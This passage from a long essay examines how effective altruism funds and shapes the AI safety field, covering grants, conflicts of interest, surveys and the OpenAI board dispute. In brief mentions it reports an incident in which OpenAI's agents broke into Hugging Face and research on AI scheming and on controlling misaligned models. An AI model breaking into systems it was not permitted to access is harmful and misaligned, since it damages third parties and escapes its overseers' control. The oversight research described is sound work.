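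That September, in "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", he explained why his earlier view was wrong. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying and hadn't bothered to reply to people who did, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. He concluded that they had no such reasons after getting to know machine learning researchers and seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He wrote mostly about what experts knew and little about the value of future people. His friends also increasingly worked on AI, which may have both helped him understand the subject and made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

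### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's early grants were small. They included a contribution to the Future of Life Institute's research programme in 2015 and $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) in 2016, despite strong reservations about the institute's research. The table lists some of the main grants since then. The 2026 amounts come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

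| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million over five years |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI | $68 million over three years |
| 2026 | Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned | More than $70 million over two years |
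| 2026 | Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million |

The grant to OpenAI is still the most controversial. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, uses it to show how closely the movement is linked to the industry. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory when it received the grant. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, since Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and could influence its approach to safety. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now president of the AI company Anthropic, and eNCA reports that Karnofsky, her husband, works there too.

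Critics say that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant helped to speed up the technology its donors feared. The grant made up nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received, which it later said totaled only about $130 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI would have failed without the grant. Approval from a funder known for worrying about AI may have helped OpenAI recruit cautious researchers, though nobody can measure that effect.

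The influence that came with the grant did not last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the directors, one of whom had worked for Open Philanthropy, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within five days.

The concern about speed goes beyond one grant. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. People who were worried about AI, or who funded others who were, therefore gave early help to two of the companies that did the most to build it.

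Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) extends the objection to the research, arguing that work on interpretability and on learning from human feedback has failed to solve alignment but has made AI systems perform better. Human feedback is a good example, because a model that does what people ask is easier to sell. The objection applies less well to tests for dangerous abilities or to Redwood's work on catching misbehaving models, because these add little to what a model can do for a customer.

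### Advice on careers

80,000 Hours is named after the length of a typical career, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. It first became known for "earning to give", the idea that some people could do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary than by working for a charity. MacAskill gave this advice to Sam Bankman-Fried. As the movement's donors grew richer, 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on doing good directly through work, and in 2016 it ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history of the movement. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

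Some people who sought advice from 80,000 Hours were unhappy with its emphasis on AI. Techdirt quotes Sam Hilton, a community organiser, who wrote in 2020 that his coach there seemed to have "a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI". The organisation's job board has also listed vacancies at the leading AI companies, which some safety advocates think helps the wrong side. Many others wanted the advice, and Coefficient Giving still refers newcomers to the job board.

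Training programmes turned some of that interest into careers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer scheme run by Stanford students, which became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them for AI companies and government institutes. So the movement has contributed more people to the workforce than its own organisations employ.

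### Investors in Anthropic, and the loss of FTX

Some of the money bought shares in Anthropic, which was founded by several former OpenAI researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, led its first funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that now makes AI safety grants under the name Macroscopic. Bankman-Fried led the next round in April 2022, and FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million raised.

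Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One defence of these investments is that venture capitalists would probably have funded a company run by well-known OpenAI researchers anyway, so refusing would have achieved little. This is plausible, but a donor who owns part of an AI company and also pays the people who evaluate it still has a conflict of interest, because the donor could lose money if they find a serious problem.

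In September 2026 an independent researcher, Kevin Bass, accused Moskovitz of funding METR, which tests Anthropic's models, while holding a large stake in the company. In TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, a Chinese interview about the movement, the technology journalist Afra dismisses the charge as a conspiracy theory because the donors have never hidden their aim of keeping AI under control. She worries more that a movement with so much money may start to decide which problems count as important. She has seen established think tanks in Washington struggle to hire AI policy analysts because movement-funded organisations offer young researchers good pay and more freedom.

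Coefficient Giving has since decided that, when it and Good Ventures make new investments in AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default give all their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is to prevent any charge that Coefficient Giving's policy grants protect its own portfolio. The foundation welcomed the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). It will gain if those companies do well, but it doesn't evaluate AI models or lobby for AI laws.

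For nine months, FTX was the field's second large source of grants. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 with Nick Beckstead as chief executive and MacAskill as an adviser, and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term causes. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned because they doubted they could honour many of their promises. Some recipients had to return money, and the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to repay about $27 million. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how much more selective it now had to be. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

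### Who pays in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors, with its best guesses where they publish no figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
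| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

The totals count a little money twice, because some of these funders give to each other. Manifund calculated Coefficient Giving's figure by adding up two of its public funds. Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure, $351 million in 2025, for technical safety, security and training people for the field. By either figure, it supplied about 70 per cent of the money in 2025, and its expected share for 2026 is 54 per cent. In August 2026, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

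The share that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune is harder to calculate. They provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, but other donors gave more than $200 million through it in 2025, across all causes. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grants this year, alongside Tallinn, and part of Lightcone Commons. Small donors matter much less than they used to. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025.

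The field still depends heavily on the movement for philanthropic money, but is becoming less dependent. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which a former head of Google funds, did not come out of effective altruism. Together they would provide $270 million, about 15 per cent of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is uncertain because the foundation hasn't yet published a list of its AI grants.

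Giving will have more than tripled in a year, so under the formula, an extra dollar would do less than a third as much good if everything else stayed the same. Jacobin argues that AI safety isn't neglected at all, since stock market investors value Anthropic, which the magazine calls a leading safety organisation, at about $1.5 trillion. But most of the money Anthropic raises pays for building and selling AI, so it shouldn't all be counted as safety spending.

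#### Companies and governments

The large AI companies don't publish comparable budgets for safety research. They probably spend a lot, because good researchers are expensive. Berger writes that some people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big companies. A hundred researchers at $2 million each would cost $200 million, more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Some corporate money also goes to outside researchers. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

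Governments give less in grants, but some have built their own institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million. Its Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers, combines money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. In the United States, two government research agencies are offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability and control.

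These sums are tiny compared with investment in AI itself. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the main part of its share offering in November 2026, about 44 times what all the donors in the table together expect to give to AI safety this year.

#### Global health

Global health has for years received more of the effective altruism movement's money than AI, as Zachary Robinson claims, but the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has recently spent more on AI. Using a public database of grants, Jacobin found that Coefficient Giving put nearly $490 million into long-term and existential risks in 2025, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health and development. The database contains only about $840 million of grants, while Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $1 billion that year. Even if all of the missing money, roughly $160 million, went to global health,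 it would close only about half of the gap.

In 2026 the two causes are much closer in funding. Coefficient Giving has promised $1 billion this year to programmes that GiveWell recommends, about as much as it expects to give to AI safety. On 30 November, a week after Jacobin published its article, Reid (2026) announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. These are commitments, but so far in 2026 Coefficient Giving has funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations. Reid accepts that more money will lower the value of each extra dollar, but expects GiveWell to keep finding more good programmes than it can pay for.

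Berger says the general rule is to equalise marginal returns. If another dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, Coefficient Giving should move money to the better fund until the difference disappears. He admits that this rule has become less useful now that nearly every fund has a bigger budget, because many of the best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until his staff found someone to start them.

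### The Anthropic share offering

The next wave of money may come from the staff of Anthropic, an AI company. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, shared a car to an event when they were doctoral students and spent the journey discussing which charities could do the most good. Pollard (2026) recounts this in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* and describes what they and their colleagues have now promised. Amodei no longer associates himself with effective altruism.

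- Anthropic will dedicate 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund.
- The seven founders say that they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.
- Anthropic will match donations by employees, in some cases with three dollars for every dollar.

Very little of this money has reached a charity. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable, a point Canelakes (2026) emphasises in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The pledge's value also moves with the share price. Sataua's October estimate in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), based on the last private valuation, was about $32 billion lower than Pollard's a month later.

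Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, cites a TechCrunch estimate that, excluding the founders' pledge, $80 billion could come from the fund, $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from matching. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 13 per cent on their second. The fund is due to receive about 847 million shares, so the fall reduced its prospective value by nearly $11 billion, almost six times the total AI safety philanthropy expected for 2026.

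Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Charities for global health and animals also hope for a share, and Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. One per cent of TechCrunch's $156 billion, spread over ten years, would add about $156 million a year to AI safety funding, less than a tenth of what donors give now. A fifth would add more than $3 billion a year, and Anthropic's shareholders would replace Moskovitz as the field's main funders.

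That would reduce the field's dependence on one family and increase its dependence on the industry it is supposed to check. In September 2026 Berger predicted that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan (2026) concluded from this, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how investors value those companies. As an example of such scrutiny, Redwood's chief scientist had just helped to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

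In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz would also lose a great deal. One colleague replied that the money might then be less necessary, presumably because a crash would mean that AI was advancing more slowly. But researchers would still need salaries, and FTX's grantees learned in 2022 that promises based on a volatile asset can fail quickly.

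### A movement that funds itself

Jacobin's main complaint is that AI safety grants let a small, privileged group pay its own members to attend conferences, hold fellowships and staff think tanks. It argues that helping the global poor, the cause that attracted many people to effective altruism, is a much lower priority.

The people who fund AI safety and the people they fund form a small circle. Muehlhauser, who defended the Singularity Institute against Karnofsky in 2012, now recommends AI grants at Coefficient Giving. The people who judge applications for Lightcone Commons include Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, the head of another AI safety fund, and Oliver Habryka, who announced the scheme. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife took a job at MATS, which his organisation has funded since 2019. People in any specialised field know one another, and these ties are not evidence of dishonesty,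 but they do make outside review more valuable. Coefficient Giving, however, has been cutting back on review to work faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the member of staff who investigated it, and a $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

The complaint is less convincing as a description of all the spending. Malaria researchers are also paid to work on something they care about, and most people would judge their grants by the quality of the research. OpenAI had little reason to flatter its critics, yet it brought in a Redwood researcher to investigate its own agents. Money also continues to go to poor countries, and Coefficient Giving's promises to GiveWell's programmes now total $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Jacobin's criticism is fairest for the conferences, fellowships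 and training schemes, which mainly produce more people like those who run them. MATS can count how many of its alumni found jobs in AI safety, but that number doesn't measure how much safer they have made AI.

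## How far the two communities overlap, and where they part

Coefficient Giving's grants to AI safety are on public record, but we can't tell from a grant whether the researcher who receives it is an effective altruist. Surveys and publication records help somewhat, but they contain much more evidence about what effective altruists think of AI than about what safety researchers think of effective altruism.

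### What effective altruists think about AI

In the effective altruism movement's 2014 survey, which let people choose several causes, 71 per cent of the 813 respondents backed work on global poverty, and 54 per cent backed work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Since the percentages add up to 125, at least a quarter of the respondents must have backed both poverty work and one of the other three causes.

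Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42 per cent of respondents had changed cause since joining the movement. Of these, 57 per cent (about 24 per cent of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty, and 54 per cent (about 23 per cent of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. The path from poverty to the far future that Gleiberman describes was therefore common, though most respondents had kept their original cause.

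The newest results come from *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which asked roughly 1,850 people how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to "top priority".

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
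| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

These figures can't be directly compared with those from 2014, when people picked the causes they supported instead of rating them all. But the yearly surveys since 2015 have used ratings. Global poverty was rated much higher than AI risk in 2015, but AI risk's rating rose steadily until the two were equal in 2024.

Involvement in the movement predicts people's priorities better than age, gender or anything else Pedersen and Moss tested. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to near-term ones. One explanation is that people come to care more about AI as they spend time with other effective altruists. Another is that those who dislike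 the emphasis on AI drift away. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Concern about AI has grown without any growth in longtermism, so a rise in longtermism can't explain it. Pedersen and Moss asked whether people agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, with one cluster of people who agreed and another who disagreed, and support had slipped very slightly since 2022. The two beliefs still go together, since people who agreed with the statement tended to rate AI higher. Donations are weaker evidence of the link. When a reader asked whether AI risk should still count as a longtermist cause, given how many people expect trouble within ten years, the reply was that respondents who rate AI highly give almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category.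 But the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about being killed by AI in 2035 would have put the money there too.

### What safety researchers think of effective altruism

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed both groups in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) draws on responses from about 125 alignment researchers. The company also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the two groups' demographics, personalities and opinions.

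The most disputed result concerns effective altruists' views on their movement's shift towards longtermist causes. About 30 per cent thought the shift was positive, and about 35 per cent disagreed. Only about 25 per cent wanted those causes to be the main focus, while 45 per cent did not. When guessing how others would answer, respondents expected far more enthusiasm than there was.

David Moss, who works on the movement's survey, objected in the comments on AE Studio's post. Moss had answers from more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations and more than 800 doing direct work on a cause, and both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. AE Studio had also asked how "promising" each cause was, and a person can call every cause promising without wanting to fund them all. Cameron Berg of AE Studio replied that the samples and questions were too different to compare.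 Moss's figures better indicate what the movement's staff would fund, because the sample is larger and the question is about resources. Moss and Berg both accepted that a significant minority thinks the movement has gone too far towards AI. In other survey answers Moss cites, 16 per cent of the people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with effective altruism named its focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

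The alignment sample is harder to judge. There is no register of AI safety researchers to sample at random, so AE Studio relied on volunteers. A survey distributed through forums such as LessWrong will probably miss safety staff at Chinese companies and professors who have never visited the site. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers a wider range of people, 111 AI experts including academics and industry staff, but groups them by job. It can therefore show how safety researchers differ from their colleagues, but not how many are effective altruists. There is no reliable percentage for the overlap.

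### A shared way of producing knowledge

In a 2024 study, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that the people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) have merged into one "epistemic community". The term means a network whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and whose claims influence policy. The researchers traced where the community's ideas came from and examined four channels through which it recruits people and establishes what it believes.

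- **Online community-building.** Forums and career advisers bring people in. The study opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company.
- **Forecasting.** Members publish estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Such numbers can direct money, as when Karnofsky cited a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.
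- **Research papers.** Technical work turns the community's concerns into problems that other scientists can study.
- **Prizes.** In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. The contest invited disagreement, but the fund had chosen the questions and decided how far an answer had to move its numbers.

Ahmed and colleagues worry that moral convictions and factual claims have become hard to separate in this community, and that its members have brought both into companies, universities and governments, where the consequences may be global and lasting. They also note that the community's influence survived the collapse of FTX and considerable public criticism.

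They worked by reading and interpreting, and deliberately left parallel communities, including AI ethics, for others to study, so it is hard to know how unusual their findings are. Climate scientists also share values, train their successors and advise governments. Forecasting is the more distinctive channel, because nobody can yet check a probability of human extinction the way scientists can check a climate model against last year's temperatures. The claim of a merger also fits only part of effective altruism. In the 2024 survey, about 30 per cent of respondents rated AI risk at or below the middle of the scale, and a person who runs a vaccination charity can be an effective altruist without using any of the four channels.

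### The distance from AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship on safety and ethics papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. Among collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author. For ethics authors the figure was 68.2 per cent.

The overall figure is higher than either group's because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but is counted only once in the total. The percentages imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety authors, 36 were between two ethics authors, and 17 were between a safety author and an ethics author. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, about 50 would have been between the two groups.

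The three percentages fit together exactly if each author is on only one side, so the calculation apparently either leaves out the many authors who used both vocabularies or assigns each of them to a side.

The links between the fields depend on a few people. Five per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of those links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one group rose from 83.1 to 89.7 per cent.

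Roytburg and Miller link the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Safety researchers say that a call for justice or inclusion often gives an engineer nothing specific to change in a model. The two groups could still work together, since a method for seeing why a model rejected a loan application could also help show whether a model is deceiving its operators.

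The study does not measure effective altruism directly, because it identified authors by their vocabulary rather than by their beliefs or funders. Its safety authors could include both committed effective altruists and people who have never heard of the movement.

### Research outside the universities

Many safety researchers publish little in academic journals, and many work for companies or non-profits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives reasons for and against this. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from within the community.

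Early alignment researchers had little choice at first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. By the time universities became interested, training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a computer science department could spend.

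Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use a chatbot to write their reviews. Non-profits can publish within days. They also avoid the pressures inside companies. According to a former OpenAI employee, lawyers and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that optimistic claims about AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

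When safety researchers don't publish in academic venues, outsiders have fewer chances to catch their mistakes. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering known methods because they don't read the established literature. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing in academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, and that they were too busy.

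Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made the most pointed version of this criticism in a 2025 paper, "Lessons from a Chimp". In the 1970s several teams reported that apes had learned sign language. Later study of the recordings suggested that the animals were often copying their trainers, and that researchers who badly wanted to talk to an ape had read too much into a few striking examples. Summerfield and colleagues saw a risk of the same mistake in research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, because a small group of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and already expected to find it. AI agents have since done real damage, as when OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, but the criticism of the research methods still holds, because a real danger makes it more important to know which tests detect it.

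Safety researchers outside universities can still expose their work to critics by posting papers before review, as most machine learning researchers now do, and then submitting them to a conference. Public trust may be harder to recover. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately excluded the public for years because its members thought they would achieve more by talking privately to researchers, executives and officials.

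### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Many commentators blamed effective altruism, and the dismissal did more than any academic dispute to set the technology industry against the movement.

Two of the four OpenAI board members who removed Sam Altman in November 2023 had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and then joined the Georgetown research centre it funded. Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, nor Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, was known as an effective altruist. Toner and McCauley could not have formed a majority without them.

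The board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman soon returned.

More evidence has come out since:

- In May 2024 Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had tried to remove her from the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.
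- A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that trust between the board and Altman had broken down. It found that the decision did not arise from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.
- In sworn testimony in 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal.

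All of these accounts come from interested parties. Toner and Sutskever were defending their own decision, and the law firm reported to a new board, which had kept Altman and published only a summary of the firm's findings. But the accounts agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. Nothing in this record shows that the four directors acted on a plan from the effective altruism movement, or because they thought AI was advancing too fast.

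Safety was still part of the background to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's charter gave its directors a duty to humanity ahead of investors, and directors who think an executive is misleading them about safety procedures can't carry out that duty. Toner and McCauley may well have taken it more seriously because of their beliefs about AI. That is a much weaker claim than the one circulating at the time, that effective altruists had tried to wreck a company to slow down AI. The episode still hurt the movement's reputation. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, lists the technology industry's reaction to the dismissal among the events that ended any hope of the movement being liked by nearly everyone.

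### Dropping the name

Since the fall of FTX and the dispute at OpenAI, many people have stopped calling themselves effective altruists and now say they work on AI safety. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, an essay on the movement's forum, calls the change a tidal wave. The Trump administration's hostility, which Forlini describes, has since given people another reason to avoid the label.

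Dario and Daniela Amodei are the best-known examples. Dario was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge, and both have close personal ties to Karnofsky. But in March 2025 Daniela told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Some effective altruists complained that this played down a close connection. The Amodeis' company sells software to banks and governments, so it has an obvious commercial reason to keep its distance from a controversial movement. People can also agree with much of what a movement recommends without wanting to belong to it. The founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares, for example, follows effective altruism's advice but does not use its name.

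Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, sees the separation as natural. AI safety now has its own training schemes, and many who join care about AI but have no particular interest in effective altruism. Olvera, a former diplomat who has worked on AI policy, says that most safety researchers she knows work on things like computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and that many would rather not be called "AI safety" people either. She says those who think AI is more than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone are a loud minority in both communities. This is her impression of her own circle, but it fits the spread of opinion in the surveys.

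*Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* warns that people who drop the effective altruism name may also stop asking whether AI safety is the best use of their time, or which parts of it matter most. It accepts that a broad coalition can't require everyone to adopt a small movement's philosophy. The essay illustrates its concern with a partly fictionalised retreat held by a renamed effective altruist group. Only three or four of the 25 attendees were vegetarian, where the writer would once have expected about 70 per cent, and a talk on donating part of one's salary mildly offended some of the audience.

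Another example is an introductory course on AI safety whose most accessible reading covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before larger dangers. The writer had met people who finished the course apparently unaware that anyone was worried about extinction. This reverses the old complaint about bait and switch, because these people arrive through everyday harms and seem never to hear about existential risk.

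One reader of the essay described three ways an organisation might lose its purpose while trying to gain influence. Its leaders may keep collecting influence until it is too late to use it. They may hire well-connected outsiders, whose priorities gradually become the organisation's own as the original staff leave. Or they may move from a community that admires people for reducing existential risk to one that doesn't, such as Washington, and continue to seek status there.

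These dangers are real for anyone who entered AI safety to do the most good. They don't apply to a computer scientist who never compared AI with malaria as a cause and just wants to stop AI systems from deceiving people. Such a person can do excellent safety research without a view on which cause matters most, so the field may lose little from the change of name. Effective altruism has more to lose, because people who leave it stop taking part in the comparison of causes that defines it.

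### MacAskill's wider agenda

MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, and that some people now treat effective altruism as a "legacy movement". He had earlier written that he worried AI safety would end up "eating" the movement. He wanted more spent on AI, but thought this would be a serious loss because AI progress might slow, the field might stop being neglected, or the argument for it might turn out to be wrong.

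In 2025 he described two common responses. Some people are content for effective altruism to fade away, and others want it to return to global health, animals and effective giving. MacAskill proposed a third course, which was to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well in every respect and not only by preventing a takeover. His list of neglected problems includes:

- the character that companies give their AI systems, and whether those systems have welfare or should have rights
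- persuasion by AI, and its effect on people's ability to find out what is true
- the use of AI by a small group of people to seize power
- gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what society does
- who governs space

He suggested that such topics should make up at least 30 per cent of what the movement teaches newcomers and about half of its public debate online. About 15 per cent of its members would work on them at first, and later 30 per cent or more. Work on existing causes would continue.

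The argument rests mainly on neglectedness. Technical safety research already has training programmes and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, while hardly anyone is preparing for AI-assisted coups. MacAskill admits that people can't all move at once, because there are few organisations to employ them. He compares the situation to AI takeover risk in about 2014.

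He adds that effective altruists are particularly valuable in AI safety itself because they look for important work that nobody else is doing. As an example of willingness to make sacrifices, he mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up much of his family's wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI. The evidence for the general claim is thin, because he mostly lists successful safety researchers with some connection to the movement and doesn't compare them with successful researchers who have none.

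A reader who thinks an AI takeover is very likely can object that nothing else on the list will matter if it happens. MacAskill replies that several people more pessimistic than he is still agree that the other problems deserve attention. Their agreement is useful but doesn't settle how much attention, and a pessimist could reasonably give those problems far less than MacAskill proposes.

MacAskill's plan offers little reassurance to people who want the movement to spend less time on AI. He lists five current causes, one of which is about AI. His illustrative new list has sixteen, of which eight are about AI, one is about global health and one is about factory farming. He says the causes shouldn't all get equal weight, and he warns against using the movement's principles as an excuse for never changing its causes. But his plan addresses the danger that a narrow field will absorb effective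 altruism, and only partly addresses the complaint that AI is pushing out everything else.

Some staff at 80,000 Hours also want to keep the two communities connected. Koehler (2025) argues in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that the organisation's web team should keep teaching the ideas and habits of thought associated with effective altruism, even though 80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI.

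### Safety advocates against the movement

Some of the sharpest criticism now comes from people who also fear AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which has received funding from Open Philanthropy and organised a 2023 statement by scientists and executives on the risk of extinction from AI. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies are a danger to humanity.

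His target is total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. The argument has four steps:

1. Total utilitarianism gives no special weight to human beings.
2. AI systems may become conscious, and could then be far more numerous than people and much better at turning energy into happiness.
3. The greatest total of well-being might therefore come from giving AI systems nearly all the world's resources, even at people's expense.
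4. People who accept this view, and who hold influential jobs at AI companies, might take chances with human survival that most of the public would reject.

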